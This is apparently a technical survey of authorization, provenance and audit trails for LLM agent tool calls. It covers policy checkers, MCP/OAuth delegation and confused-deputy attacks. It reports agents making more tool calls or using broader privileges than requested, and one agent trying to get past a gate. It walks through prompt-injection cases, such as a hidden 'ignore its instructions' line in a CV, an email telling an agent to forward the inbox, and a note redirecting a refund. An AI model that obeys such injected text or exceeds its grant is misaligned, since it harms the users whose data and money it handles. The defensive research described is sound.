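# Permissions, provenance and audit trails for the tool calls of LLM agents, and the use of explicit entity-relation representations

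## Tool calls, permissions and records: the basic ideas

An LLM agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a large language model (LLM) choose actions as well as write text. The model acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`. Ordinary code called the *harness* builds the model's prompt, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory and logs. These agents read mail, edit files, issue refunds and change customer records, so they raise questions that security engineers have long asked about people and programs: what the agent may do, what led it to a particular action, and how anyone can check afterwards.

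A small office task shows most of the difficulties. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that must write a report from approved records, have it reviewed and send the result to a designated recipient. We will call the recipient Alice and make her the contact at a partner organization. We also assume that a second agent does the review and that the user wants to approve the report before it leaves the company.

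### One turn of the agent

The basic loop is much the same across vendors. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, the two companies' guides for developers, describe it in nearly identical steps:

1. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which states what arguments the function takes and of what type.
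2. The model replies with text or with one or more tool calls, each giving a function name and its arguments.
3. The harness reads the name and arguments and runs the matching code.
4. The harness sends a new request that contains the earlier messages, the model's tool call and the tool's output.
5. The model answers the user or makes further calls, in which case the harness goes back to step 3.

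The model writes a request to send an email, and no mail goes out until the harness acts on it. In OpenAI's sample code, the harness checks whether the function name is `send_email` and, if so, takes `to` and `body` from the arguments and sends the message. A schema can ensure that `to` contains text, but not that the text is Alice's address or that Alice should receive the message.

The natural place for a check is between the model's request and its execution. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) focus their whole review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, on this moment, and they hold that a harmless-looking read needs a decision just as a payment does. With some tools, the developer has little chance to inspect each call before it runs. Anthropic's own servers run web search and a few other operations, for example, and the developer's code usually receives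 the record only after execution. The developer can still decide whether to enable such a tool.

### Instructions and data in the same text

In most software, a programmer fixes the possible sequences of steps in advance. The user of a web shop can type anything into the address field without changing which functions the refund page calls. Zhou and Zhang write that conventional systems fix their call graphs in code and keep control logic apart from untrusted data, whereas an agent composes its control flow at run time from natural language that mixes instructions with outside observations. After seeing the first few records, the assistant decides how many more to read, and everything it reads goes into the same prompt as the user's request.

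This makes *prompt injection* possible, in which a model wrongly treats text in outside content as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may obey. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this completely by passing the input through a channel that the database engine never interprets as a command. An LLM has no such channel, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some passages as data and train models to give them less weight, but David C argues that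 this only makes an attack less likely to succeed. He recommends logging tool use and limiting the system's actions in ways that do not depend on an LLM.

How often injected text succeeds varies widely between models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might run in high volume, attempted the forbidden call in 60% of trials on average. The 15 flagship models did so in 19%, and at least one of them never did. The test ran in a sandbox, so it doesn't directly measure how many real systems attackers have breached. Still, the results make it hard to rely on the model's own judgement as the safeguard, particularly since both groups included models with high rates. Hostile text can also come from tool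 servers, as well as from documents. The security firm Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text placed in a tool's own description) in 22% of the tool servers it had flagged as suspicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

### Permission, provenance and the audit trail

For any tool call, we can ask whether it was permitted, where its content came from, and whether someone can show both afterwards. These questions are easy to confuse, and a system can do well on one while failing another.

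Permission concerns the rules in force when the harness runs the call, and *provenance* concerns where content came from. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), an introduction to the web standard for provenance, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing. For an agent, provenance is a record of where a value or an action came from and what influenced it. In *ToolFence* (2026), an authorization system by Yanjie Li and colleagues, each argument of a call can carry a tag that identifies its source as the user, the output of a named tool or the model itself. In the call that sends the summary, `to` might carry the tag for the company directory and `body` the tag for the model.

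A tag of this kind shows only where something came from. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause a payment without justifying it. A full record of the agent's run would show the note's influence but would not make the payment any more justified.

An *audit trail* is a time-ordered record of actions and decisions from which a third party can reconstruct what happened. The definitions in *audit trail*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, require the record to be complete enough to reconstruct the events around a transaction from its beginning to its result. A list of executed calls will often fall short of this standard.

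In the report task, one of the three answers can be satisfactory when another is not. The assistant may be allowed to mail Alice, while a figure in the summary comes from a record that an outsider has tampered with. Or the user may type the recipient's address personally, so its origin is certain, but company policy forbids mail to that firm. A call can also be permitted and use trustworthy data, yet leave no useful record. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an agent that uses a shared administrator account to give an employee access to some data. The log records only the account, so nobody can later find out who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it.

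### Grants, permissions and approvals

The vocabulary for permissions is older than LLMs, though its usage has never been quite uniform. A *principal* is a user, agent or service that can hold authority and be held to account. Zhou and Zhang define its *authority* as the resources it may access and the effects it may produce. A *permission* is a policy entry that allows a specific operation on a specific resource, such as reading one file. A *grant* is the part of the user's authority that the user delegates to the agent for a task, under stated conditions and within the organization's rules. An *approval* is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive action or to a wider grant.

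The user's grant for the report might cover reading the approved records, showing the draft to the reviewing agent and sending the finished summary to Alice. The entry that allows the assistant to open one particular record is a permission. The user's confirmation, after reading the summary, that it may be sent is an approval of that text for that recipient.

Listing a tool in the prompt does not limit how the model can use it. If `send_email` is on the list, the model can request an email to anyone, and the harness can send it. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes controls over which tools a model sees from controls over whether a particular call, with its particular values, may run. An audit of three widely used toolkits for building agents (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit) found that all three provide the first kind of control by default and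 none provides the second. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to one chosen by the attacker. Developers can add the missing check themselves, and some newer harnesses build it in. For example, *Agentao* (2026) separates registering a tool from deciding whether to allow each call, refuse it or ask the user.

The distinction matters even when nobody is attacking. A customer who asks a banking agent to "check my balance" needs one lookup, but the agent may also fetch the transaction history and card details because it has tools for them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured such extra calls in *OverAct*, using 720 requests in eight areas such as banking and healthcare, each with six tools. Annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request, and a model's score was the number of tools it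 called divided by the size of that set. All seven models averaged above 1, with scores from 1.18 to 2.39. The model with the lowest score also left out the most tools that it needed, which makes its score less reassuring.

Zhang and colleagues offer a simple account of why this happens. Let θ be the probability that a tool is needed, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a needed tool and c⁺ the cost of calling an unneeded one. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺, and omitting it has an expected cost of θc⁻. Calling is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

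θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If an omission counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary call, a tool is worth calling whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds one in ten, and many marginal tools pass that threshold. This is an interpretation of the models' behaviour, and the experiment does not establish that they make any such calculation. It fits the finding that precise requests produced almost no unnecessary calls, while vague versions of the same requests led to about 2.7 times as many calls as necessary. The standard for a necessary call is deliberately strict, counting only what the user's literal words require. Some users would welcome a little extra information with their balance, but that does not mean they authorized the access needed to get it.

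Most of the proposed remedies still draw on two principles that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. *Complete mediation* means that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that a system that remembers the result of an earlier check must update it when the authority changes, which applies directly to agents.

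### Where the report needs authority

Zhou and Zhang mark four points in the report task where the assistant needs authority to cross a boundary. The function names below are illustrative.

| Point | Possible call | What the grant must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | `read_record(id)` | Access to this record, as one of the approved ones |
| Delegating | `request_review(draft)` | Sharing the draft with another principal |
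| Using a hosted service | `analyse_online(data)` | Disclosing the data to the service |
| Sending | `send_email(to, body)` | This content and this recipient, once the user has approved |

Permission for one step does not carry over to the next. Permission to read a record does not include permission to pass it on, and a reviewing agent that may see the draft does not automatically get access to the records the draft is based on.

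The hosted service also shows why least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a fixed program. The assistant could analyse the records on the company's own machines or upload a larger set of data to an outside service. If it chooses the upload, that plan may need every permission it has, in which case a tool that trims unused permissions would find nothing to remove, even though the task did not require the disclosure. An assessment of privilege therefore has to include the choice of plan, which the developer of an ordinary program makes before anyone uses it.

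Suppose one of the records contains the line "please also copy Bob", and a trusted company directory gives Alice's address. Both affect where the summary goes, but the directory only supplies a detail within the grant, while the line in the record would add a new recipient. Adding Bob would widen the grant, so the assistant needs approval from someone entitled to widen it. Checking that the record is relevant to the task, or even that its contents are true, would not establish that such a person had approved the change.

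An approval can also become outdated before the message is sent. The user may withdraw it while the message waits in a queue, Alice may leave the partner organization, or the assistant may revise the summary after the user has approved it. In each case the record of the approval still exists, and the code that sends the mail may still accept it. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks is quite relevant here, because an agent can revise its plan at every turn and the person who gave the approval may not be watching.

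### Entities and relations

The facts needed for these checks tend to be in different places, with the grant in a policy file, the address in a directory and the approval somewhere in a conversation. An *entity-relation graph* brings them together as typed things, such as users, grants, document versions and tool calls, joined by typed links that a program can query. For the report, the graph might record that the user issued a grant for sending to Alice, that the user approved version 2 of the summary, and that the pending email contains version 3. A short query then shows that the outgoing version lacks an approval, which a person scrolling through a long log could easily overlook. Surapani and colleagues want two graphs at every call, one for who delegated authority to whom and another for where content came from and where it may go, because the decision depends on both. A graph is reliable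 only if its links are correct. Wang and colleagues point out that the harness can log directly that a call used a certain document, but a person or a model has to judge whether the document supports the action, and that judgement can be wrong.

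## Permission rules checked at each tool call

A developer can write a *policy*, a set of rules for which tool calls an agent may make, and have ordinary code check every request against it. The model can still request any call, but it takes no part in the check, so fooling the model is not enough to get a forbidden call through.

### From request to verdict

The check happens after the model's reply and before the tool runs:

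1. The harness receives the requested call and holds it.
2. The checking code finds the rules for the named tool.
3. It puts the call's actual arguments into each rule's conditions and works out whether they hold.
4. It returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask.
5. The harness runs an allowed call unchanged. For a denied call, it sends the model an error message, usually with the reason, so that the agent can try another way. If the verdict is ask, it waits for a person.

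Suppose the user has approved version 2 of the summary for Alice. A rule for sending it could look like this:

```
allow send_email
when to == "alice@partner.example"
 and body == [text of version 2]
```

A call that sends version 2 to Alice meets both conditions. A call that emails Bob matches no rule, and a cautious policy denies any call that no rule allows. A call that sends version 3 also fails, even if it goes to Alice. Asking the user about the new text would be more helpful than refusing, and a second rule can require this. The first rule covers both arguments of our `send_email`. If the real function also had a `cc` argument, the rule would let the model copy anyone.

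Small mistakes in the checking code can matter just as much. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic built for agents that handle payments, tests whether the tool, accounts and other sensitive values are on approved lists and whether the amount is between zero and a ceiling. It also requires an identifier that limits repeated payments, and it denies the call if any error occurs during the check. An early prototype let through an amount of NaN ("not a number") because a naive comparison with the ceiling did not catch it. The corrected version blocked all 48 hand-made attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each denial.

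*Metis* (2026), a research system for software agents, applies its planning-mode restrictions before any ordinary rule, so an earlier "allow" cannot authorize a change while the agent is meant only to plan. When the model requests several calls at once, Metis asks the user every necessary question and resolves them all before any of the calls takes effect.

### Progent: a model drafts, a solver checks

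*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write a policy for each task, because few users would do so themselves. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments, which can compare values, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the agent stops, the user decides or the agent's model gets an error message. The code that checks each call does not use a model. It applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

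The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It may propose changes later, because many tasks' requirements become clear only during the work. In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for reading recent mail and posting a summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools needed. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which might lead the model to propose adding `send_email`.

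Progent has to distinguish changes that add permissions from changes that only remove them. Let Allowed(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A call belongs to this set if no "forbid" rule matches it and at least one "allow" rule does. A new policy P′ is a narrowing of P if

Allowed(P′) ⊆ Allowed(P).

Any other change counts as an expansion. To compare the sets, Progent turns both policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of formulas. Listing the sets' members would not work because the sets can be infinite, since the body of an email can be any text. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would accept and P would not. The change needs approval if there are any, and otherwise takes effect automatically. Replacing Alice with Bob in our rule would count as an expansion, even though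 the number of recipients stays the same, because the old policy blocked messages to Bob.

Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*. This guarantee covers only changes, so it does not protect against a first draft that allows too much.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which tool outputs contain injected instructions. It had little effect on the agent's ordinary work. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

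In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver's warnings did not stop any of them. The protection came from the rules that the model had drafted. The first draft, with no later changes, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to do, at least on this benchmark.

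### Rules about resources and past events

A Progent rule applies to one tool, so if an agent can reach the same calendar through a function call and through a web browser, the developer has to write the restriction twice and keep both versions consistent. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead. The application arranges its resources in a hierarchy, such as year, month and day for a calendar. Each permission pairs a place in the hierarchy with an action, such as reading June 2026.

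In AC4A, a *permission function* supplied by the application determines which permissions each call needs. A second function subtracts the permissions that the user has granted, one at a time. If a call needs permission to read June and July but the user has granted only June, July remains, so AC4A blocks the call and shows the user what was missing. For an agent that uses a browser, AC4A hides the forbidden parts of the page from the agent.

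Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with a simple game and with a flight booking that involves Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. They do not report attack or task-completion rates, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how well it resists attacks. AC4A has no direct way to allow purchases below $200, and permissions last until someone removes them. If a user lets an agent change one appointment, the agent may later delete another on the same day.

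Other conditions depend on what happened earlier in the task. The system FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, records messages, tool calls and results as a graph of events and their possible influences on one another. Developers write its rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying facts. We could express the need for approval in the report task as

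```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", so FORGE blocks action *a* if it sends something outside the company without a recorded approval. The developer would define `HasApproval` to require an approval of this exact text for this recipient. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, which lets them follow a chain of any length. For example, an email counts as tainted if it depends on an untrusted document or on anything tainted. A denial overrides any permission. With a finite set of facts, Datalog always reaches a single answer. In FORGE's customer-service tests, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

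Those tests used τ²-Bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under long written policies. Palumbo and colleagues translated the policies into Datalog and kept the written versions in the prompt. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though one of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where FORGE had blocked a tool call, which suggests that explaining a refusal can help an agent correct its mistake.

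### Letting a model supply the facts

Fixed rules work best with facts that a program can look up, but deciding whether a payment is what the user asked for usually requires interpretation. Developers could have a second model approve or reject each call, but injected text can manipulate that model too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a compromise in which a model extracts structured attributes and fixed rules determine whether to allow the call. It gives MetaPermit and IntentCap as examples.

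Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a model answer five questions about every proposed call, each with a short list of possible answers:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear?
- Is the action risky?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the user's request justify the arguments?

A fixed, ordered list of rules turns the answers into a verdict. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund Bob $1,500, but a note in the transaction history contains an instruction to send the money to Eve. The payment tool suits the goal, but nothing in the user's request justifies paying Eve, so the rules deny the call. The agent can then try again with Bob's account. The same rules cover refunds, emails and file edits, so nobody has to list every legitimate payee in advance.

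Ma and colleagues tested the attributes directly by giving the model 95 malicious calls along with injected text that revealed the rules and told it how to answer. The text changed the risk rating in 16.8% of cases, but none of the calls was allowed. When they repeated each of 50 queries 20 times, the verdict was the same every time for only 42% of the queries, compared with 32% when the model gave the verdict directly. Verdicts varied because the model often changed its answers, although the rules always give the same verdict for the same answers.

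*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system in which the model proposes a *lease*, a short-lived permission for one operation with its arguments, budget and expiry. Fixed code then checks that each field of the lease comes from a kind of source allowed to fill it (argument provenance). For instance, only the user can supply a destination, so a record that contains "please also copy Bob" could not add Bob to our email. In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, the checker accepted no unsafe action. When Zheng and colleagues merged all the sources into one trusted category, the checker accepted 94% of the actions it should have denied. These tests cover only the checker, and Zheng and colleagues leave attacks on a complete running agent to future work.

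For Progent, MetaPermit and FORGE, there are results from complete agents under attack. The arrows show the change when the system was added:

| System | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little changed |
| MetaPermit | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0% | 62.4% → 50.1% |
| MetaPermit | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.85% → 0.08% | 62.8% → 53.9% |
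| FORGE | AgentDojo, GPT-4o with the user's request repeated | 14.1% → 0.9% | 72.5% → 63.8% |

The rows do not form a ranking, because the attacks, models and starting points differ. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks they considered unrealistic. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones can be harder to fool even without an added defence. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

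MetaPermit's effect on task completion deserves more attention than the last percentage point of security. It performed poorly on AgentDyn, which contains open-ended tasks where instructions from third parties are sometimes useful. With Qwen3-235B, it reduced the share of completed shopping tasks from 45% to 9% and of completed GitHub tasks from 69% to 19%. The two rival defences that Ma and colleagues tested did even worse on these tasks. An agent following a colleague's legitimate instructions can look much like one following an attacker's, and none of these methods can easily distinguish the two.

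### What developers use in practice

By default, the three toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited run tool calls without checking each one against permission rules. LangChain can notify a developer's code of each call, but that code cannot reliably stop the call. Stripe's restricted keys limit which kinds of operation an agent can perform, but the toolkit passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

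Coding agents tend to have more built-in controls. According to Ma and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine coarse permission rules with a model's judgement of individual actions. Claude Code also reads developers' plain-language instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. The model has to interpret a "do not" in this file, whereas a `deny` rule in the permission settings blocks the action before the agent can take it. Developers can easily write the instruction and assume that it also blocks the action.

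Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, used a model to compare the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's documented controls. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close a match Yan required. The method found about two thirds of the eligible rules, so the figures describe only those. Some of the unmatched rules are too vague for any permission setting to enforce. But developers get no feedback about which rules Claude Code will enforce and which it leaves to the model.

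*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a small experiment that compares the two approaches by testing four coding agents with a rules file and, separately, with a gate in front of risky services. Attempts to get past the gate occurred in 5 of 90 steps, all by the same agent, and the gate stopped every one. The effect of the rules file varied by agent, and it reduced Codex CLI's score on the task's hidden tests by a third. The experiment shows that written instructions can lower an agent's performance without enforcing anything, but it had too few attempts to show how the gate would fare against a determined attacker.

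### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

So far the rules have dealt with calls one at a time. The permissions that a task needs also depend on how the agent decides to do it. Let π be a plan, A(π) the set of permissions that its steps require and G the set of permissions in the user's grant. The agent should prefer a plan for which

A(π) ⊆ G.

In the report task, analysing the records through the hosted service requires permission to disclose them, while analysing them locally does not. If G does not include that permission, only the local plan satisfies the condition. If no plan satisfies it, the assistant has to ask for a wider grant or leave part of the work undone. The comparison must allow for permissions that include others. For example, permission to read a folder normally covers every file in it.

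MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, shows how a program can work out the permissions for a plan. Zhou and Zhang describe it as selecting permissions that cover a proposed plan. It uses OAuth scopes, the named bundles of access that online services attach to a login token, and takes into account that some scopes contain others. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it then makes the final choice with an integer program, a method for finding the cheapest combination of whole-number choices. In a basic program of this kind, each scope *s* has a cost *c*ₛ that reflects how much access it gives, and *x*ₛ is 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 if not. The program minimizes

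Σₛ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ

on the condition that at least one chosen scope covers each call in the plan. Suppose that reading the records folder costs 1, reading the whole drive costs 5 and uploading to the service costs 4. For the hosted plan, the program would choose the folder and the upload, at a cost of 5, which beats the drive and the upload at 9. This is the cheapest way to carry out the hosted plan, but it still includes a disclosure outside G.

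There may not be a single smallest set of permissions either. One scope might allow access to every file in a folder, and another to every file the agent created, wherever it is stored. If the agent needs a file that both scopes cover, neither is strictly narrower, and the choice depends on the weights someone assigns to them. *Incomparable Minima* notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best solution is unique.

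Agents do not reliably choose the least-privileged tool that can do the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. The paper attributes this partly to systems that enforce privilege only when a call runs, which leaves the agent without privilege information while it plans. Even with that information, an agent often can't list all its steps at the start, so the harness has to compare A(π) with G again as the plan grows. It must also still check each call in case the model departs from the plan.

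### Who writes the rules

Developers of these systems disagree about whether a model should help write the policy. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of it should come from a model, even during preparation, because the same injection that corrupts a call could corrupt the rule meant to stop it. On this view, the operator should set the approved accounts and spending limits, and these should stay fixed throughout the conversation. Shi and colleagues accept a policy written by a model because the model drafts the first version from the user's request alone and later expansions need approval. Their position seems more practical for a general assistant, whose tasks nobody can list in advance. For an agent that only issues refunds, the operator already knows the limits, so there is little reason to have a model generate them.

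The checking code enforces the rules as written, whoever wrote them. Palumbo and colleagues also allow a model to translate written policies into Datalog, but they recommend checking, before the rules are used, that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements. AC4A relies heavily on the application developer to write the permission function correctly. If the function reports that a call reads only January when it reads until mid-February, the user's restriction fails without warning. In the sample code for the game, an operation counts as a write only if its name contains "delete", so if a developer later added a function called `clear_history`, read permission would be enough to run it. On web pages, unmapped elements stay visible by default.

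If rules are too strict, people who face constant refusals may start approving everything. Surapani and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and propose measuring false denials, the burden on users and delay alongside the attacks prevented. Users usually notice a rule that blocks too much because their work stops, but a rule that allows too much can go unnoticed for a long time because the harness records each unwanted call as permitted.

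## Delegated credentials and human approval

The permission rules described so far run in the agent's harness. A mail server or file store usually belongs to someone else and has no access to those rules. It receives a request with a credential attached, so the credential has to establish who is asking and what they may do.

Most online services use OAuth for this, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Once the user consents, the program receives an *access token*, a string that carries one or more scopes, and attaches it to each request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, builds on OAuth. MCP's developer kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP began in November 2024 with no authorization rules.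 It adopted OAuth in March 2025 and has changed the rules in every revision since, according to Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026), so older servers may still follow outdated ones.

### One request under MCP

Suppose the assistant needs to read the approved records from an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current specification, sets out this sequence for servers that clients reach over the web:

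1. The MCP client, which is the part of the harness that talks to tool servers, asks for a record without a token. The server refuses and returns the address of its metadata, usually with the scope required, such as `files:read`.
2. The client uses the metadata to find the *authorization server*, which logs users in and issues tokens. It notes that server's official name, the *issuer*.
3. The client identifies itself, preferably with a web address where the authorization server can read a description of it.
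4. The client creates a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request includes a hash of the secret, the scopes and a `resource` parameter that names the MCP server.
5. The user agrees, and the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code and, normally, the issuer's name.
6. The client compares this name with the one it noted earlier. If they match, it sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server and receives an access token.
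7. The client repeats its request with the token. The MCP server checks that the token is meant for this server and that its scopes cover the request.

A stolen code is useless without the secret. The issuer check prevents a malicious authorization server from collecting a code that a legitimate one issued, and the `resource` parameter prevents a token for the records from working at the mail server.

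If the assistant later needs to write a file, the server refuses again and names the missing scope. The client then asks for a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, which MCP calls *step-up authorization*. The client's access therefore tends to grow during a task, whereas Progent's automatic policy changes can only reduce it.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers on the user's own machine take their credentials from the local environment. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* compares 39 public servers against 23 requirements in MCP's July 2026 revision, but about a third of the entries had no observation as of early November.

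Companies can also remove the individual consent screens. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an MCP extension in which the company's identity provider, the system that employees log in to, decides who may use each server. When an employee logs in, the client receives a signed identity statement, which it exchanges for access tokens. Administrators then have one policy and one log to manage. But such a token shows only that the company lets the employee use the service, not that the employee asked for a particular task.

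### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that holds authority on behalf of one party and lets another party trick it into misusing that authority. An agent that can send the user's mail and obeys an instruction hidden in a document fits this description. Ordinary servers can make the same mistake without any language model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a proxy, an MCP server that passes requests to another company's service and uses the same client ID there for all its own clients:

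1. The user connects through the proxy and consents. The service leaves a cookie in the browser that records consent for the proxy's ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send codes.
3. The attacker persuades the user to click a link that starts an authorization request for this client.
4. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
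5. The proxy sends a code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can now act as the user.

The user consented to the proxy but not to the attacker's client. MCP therefore requires such a proxy to keep a list of the clients that each user has approved, and to show its own consent page before it contacts the service. The page must name the client, the scopes and the address that will receive the result.

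An MCP server must refuse any token meant for a different service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another service to obtain a separate token and forbids it to forward the client's. A forwarded token may also cause the second service to log the request under the wrong identity.

### Passing authority on, or withholding it

In the report task, the assistant asks a second agent to review the draft. If the assistant shares its own token, the second agent gets all of the assistant's access, and the service can't tell the two agents apart. Zhou and Zhang describe proposals for *authenticated delegation*, which use identity protocols to link the user, the agent and the scope of the agent's authority.

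Some tokens also let their holder narrow them before passing them on, which is known as *attenuation*. Zhou and Zhang mention CAPMAS, a system that does this with a type of token called a macaroon. Macaroons rely on a keyed hash (HMAC), which only someone with the key can compute. The service creates a token by computing

t₀ = HMAC(k, id),

where k is the service's secret key and id identifies the token. The assistant can add a restriction c₁, such as "read draft 2 only", by computing

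t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁).

The delegator gives the reviewing agent id, c₁ and t₁ but keeps t₀. The service can recompute t₁ from k, and then checks that the request satisfies c₁. The reviewing agent can add restrictions in the same way. It cannot remove c₁, because that would require t₀, which nobody can feasibly compute from t₁.

Attenuation prevents authority from growing as agents pass it on, but the first token may already allow too much, particularly if a model chose its scope. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) applies a similar principle to approvals. Let hᵢ be 1 if the i-th agent on a path of calls needs approval for an action, and 0 otherwise. The action needs approval whenever

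h₁ ∨ h₂ ∨ … ∨ hₙ = 1,

where ∨ means "or". An assistant that needs approval to send the report therefore can't avoid it by asking the reviewing agent to send it.

Even a narrow token is a risk if an attacker can make the agent reveal it. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual arrangement *authorization by exposure*, because the agent can act only by holding a key or token that it could also leak. The paper cites an audit that found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code.

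Several systems therefore keep credentials in a separate program, which uses them on the agent's behalf. MiniScope, which selects OAuth scopes for a plan, works this way. The agent has no credentials to leak, but it can still request a harmful operation. Unless the separate program checks what the user authorized, it becomes a confused deputy too.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has finished some of these standards, including the `resource` parameter. MCP's specification still cites OAuth 2.1 and the web-address method of identifying clients as drafts, and the identity statement in Carleton's extension is also a draft. These documents cover who is calling and which broad scopes they have. Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, proposes narrower authority that covers one tool call with exact arguments and expires once used. This proposal is an individual's draft that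 the IETF has not adopted, and it lapses in February 2027.

### How a correct policy gets lost

In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows the assistant to send summary S to Alice, and the harness records this correctly. The harness then obtains a token for the mail service, but the token's only relevant scope is a general permission to send mail. The service can validate the token and still deliver S to Bob, because the token contains neither the recipient nor the text.

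To rule this out, Zhou and Zhang require that

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| P | The approved policy | The assistant may send S to Alice |
| M(P) | The credentials and checks that put P into practice | A token for sending mail |
| E(M(P)) | All the effects that these controls allow | Any message to any address |
| α | A translation from concrete effects into the policy's terms | A request to Bob's address becomes "send S to Bob" |
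| ⟦P⟧ | All the effects that P allows | Only "send S to Alice" |

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. "Send S to Bob" is on the left but not on the right, so the condition fails. It fails even if the assistant never writes to Bob, because the condition is about what the controls would let the assistant do.

The developer can fix this by adding a check to M(P). If all mail must pass through a gate that compares the recipient and text with P, the token's broad scope no longer matters. The gate may block some messages that P allows, which is inconvenient but doesn't violate the condition.

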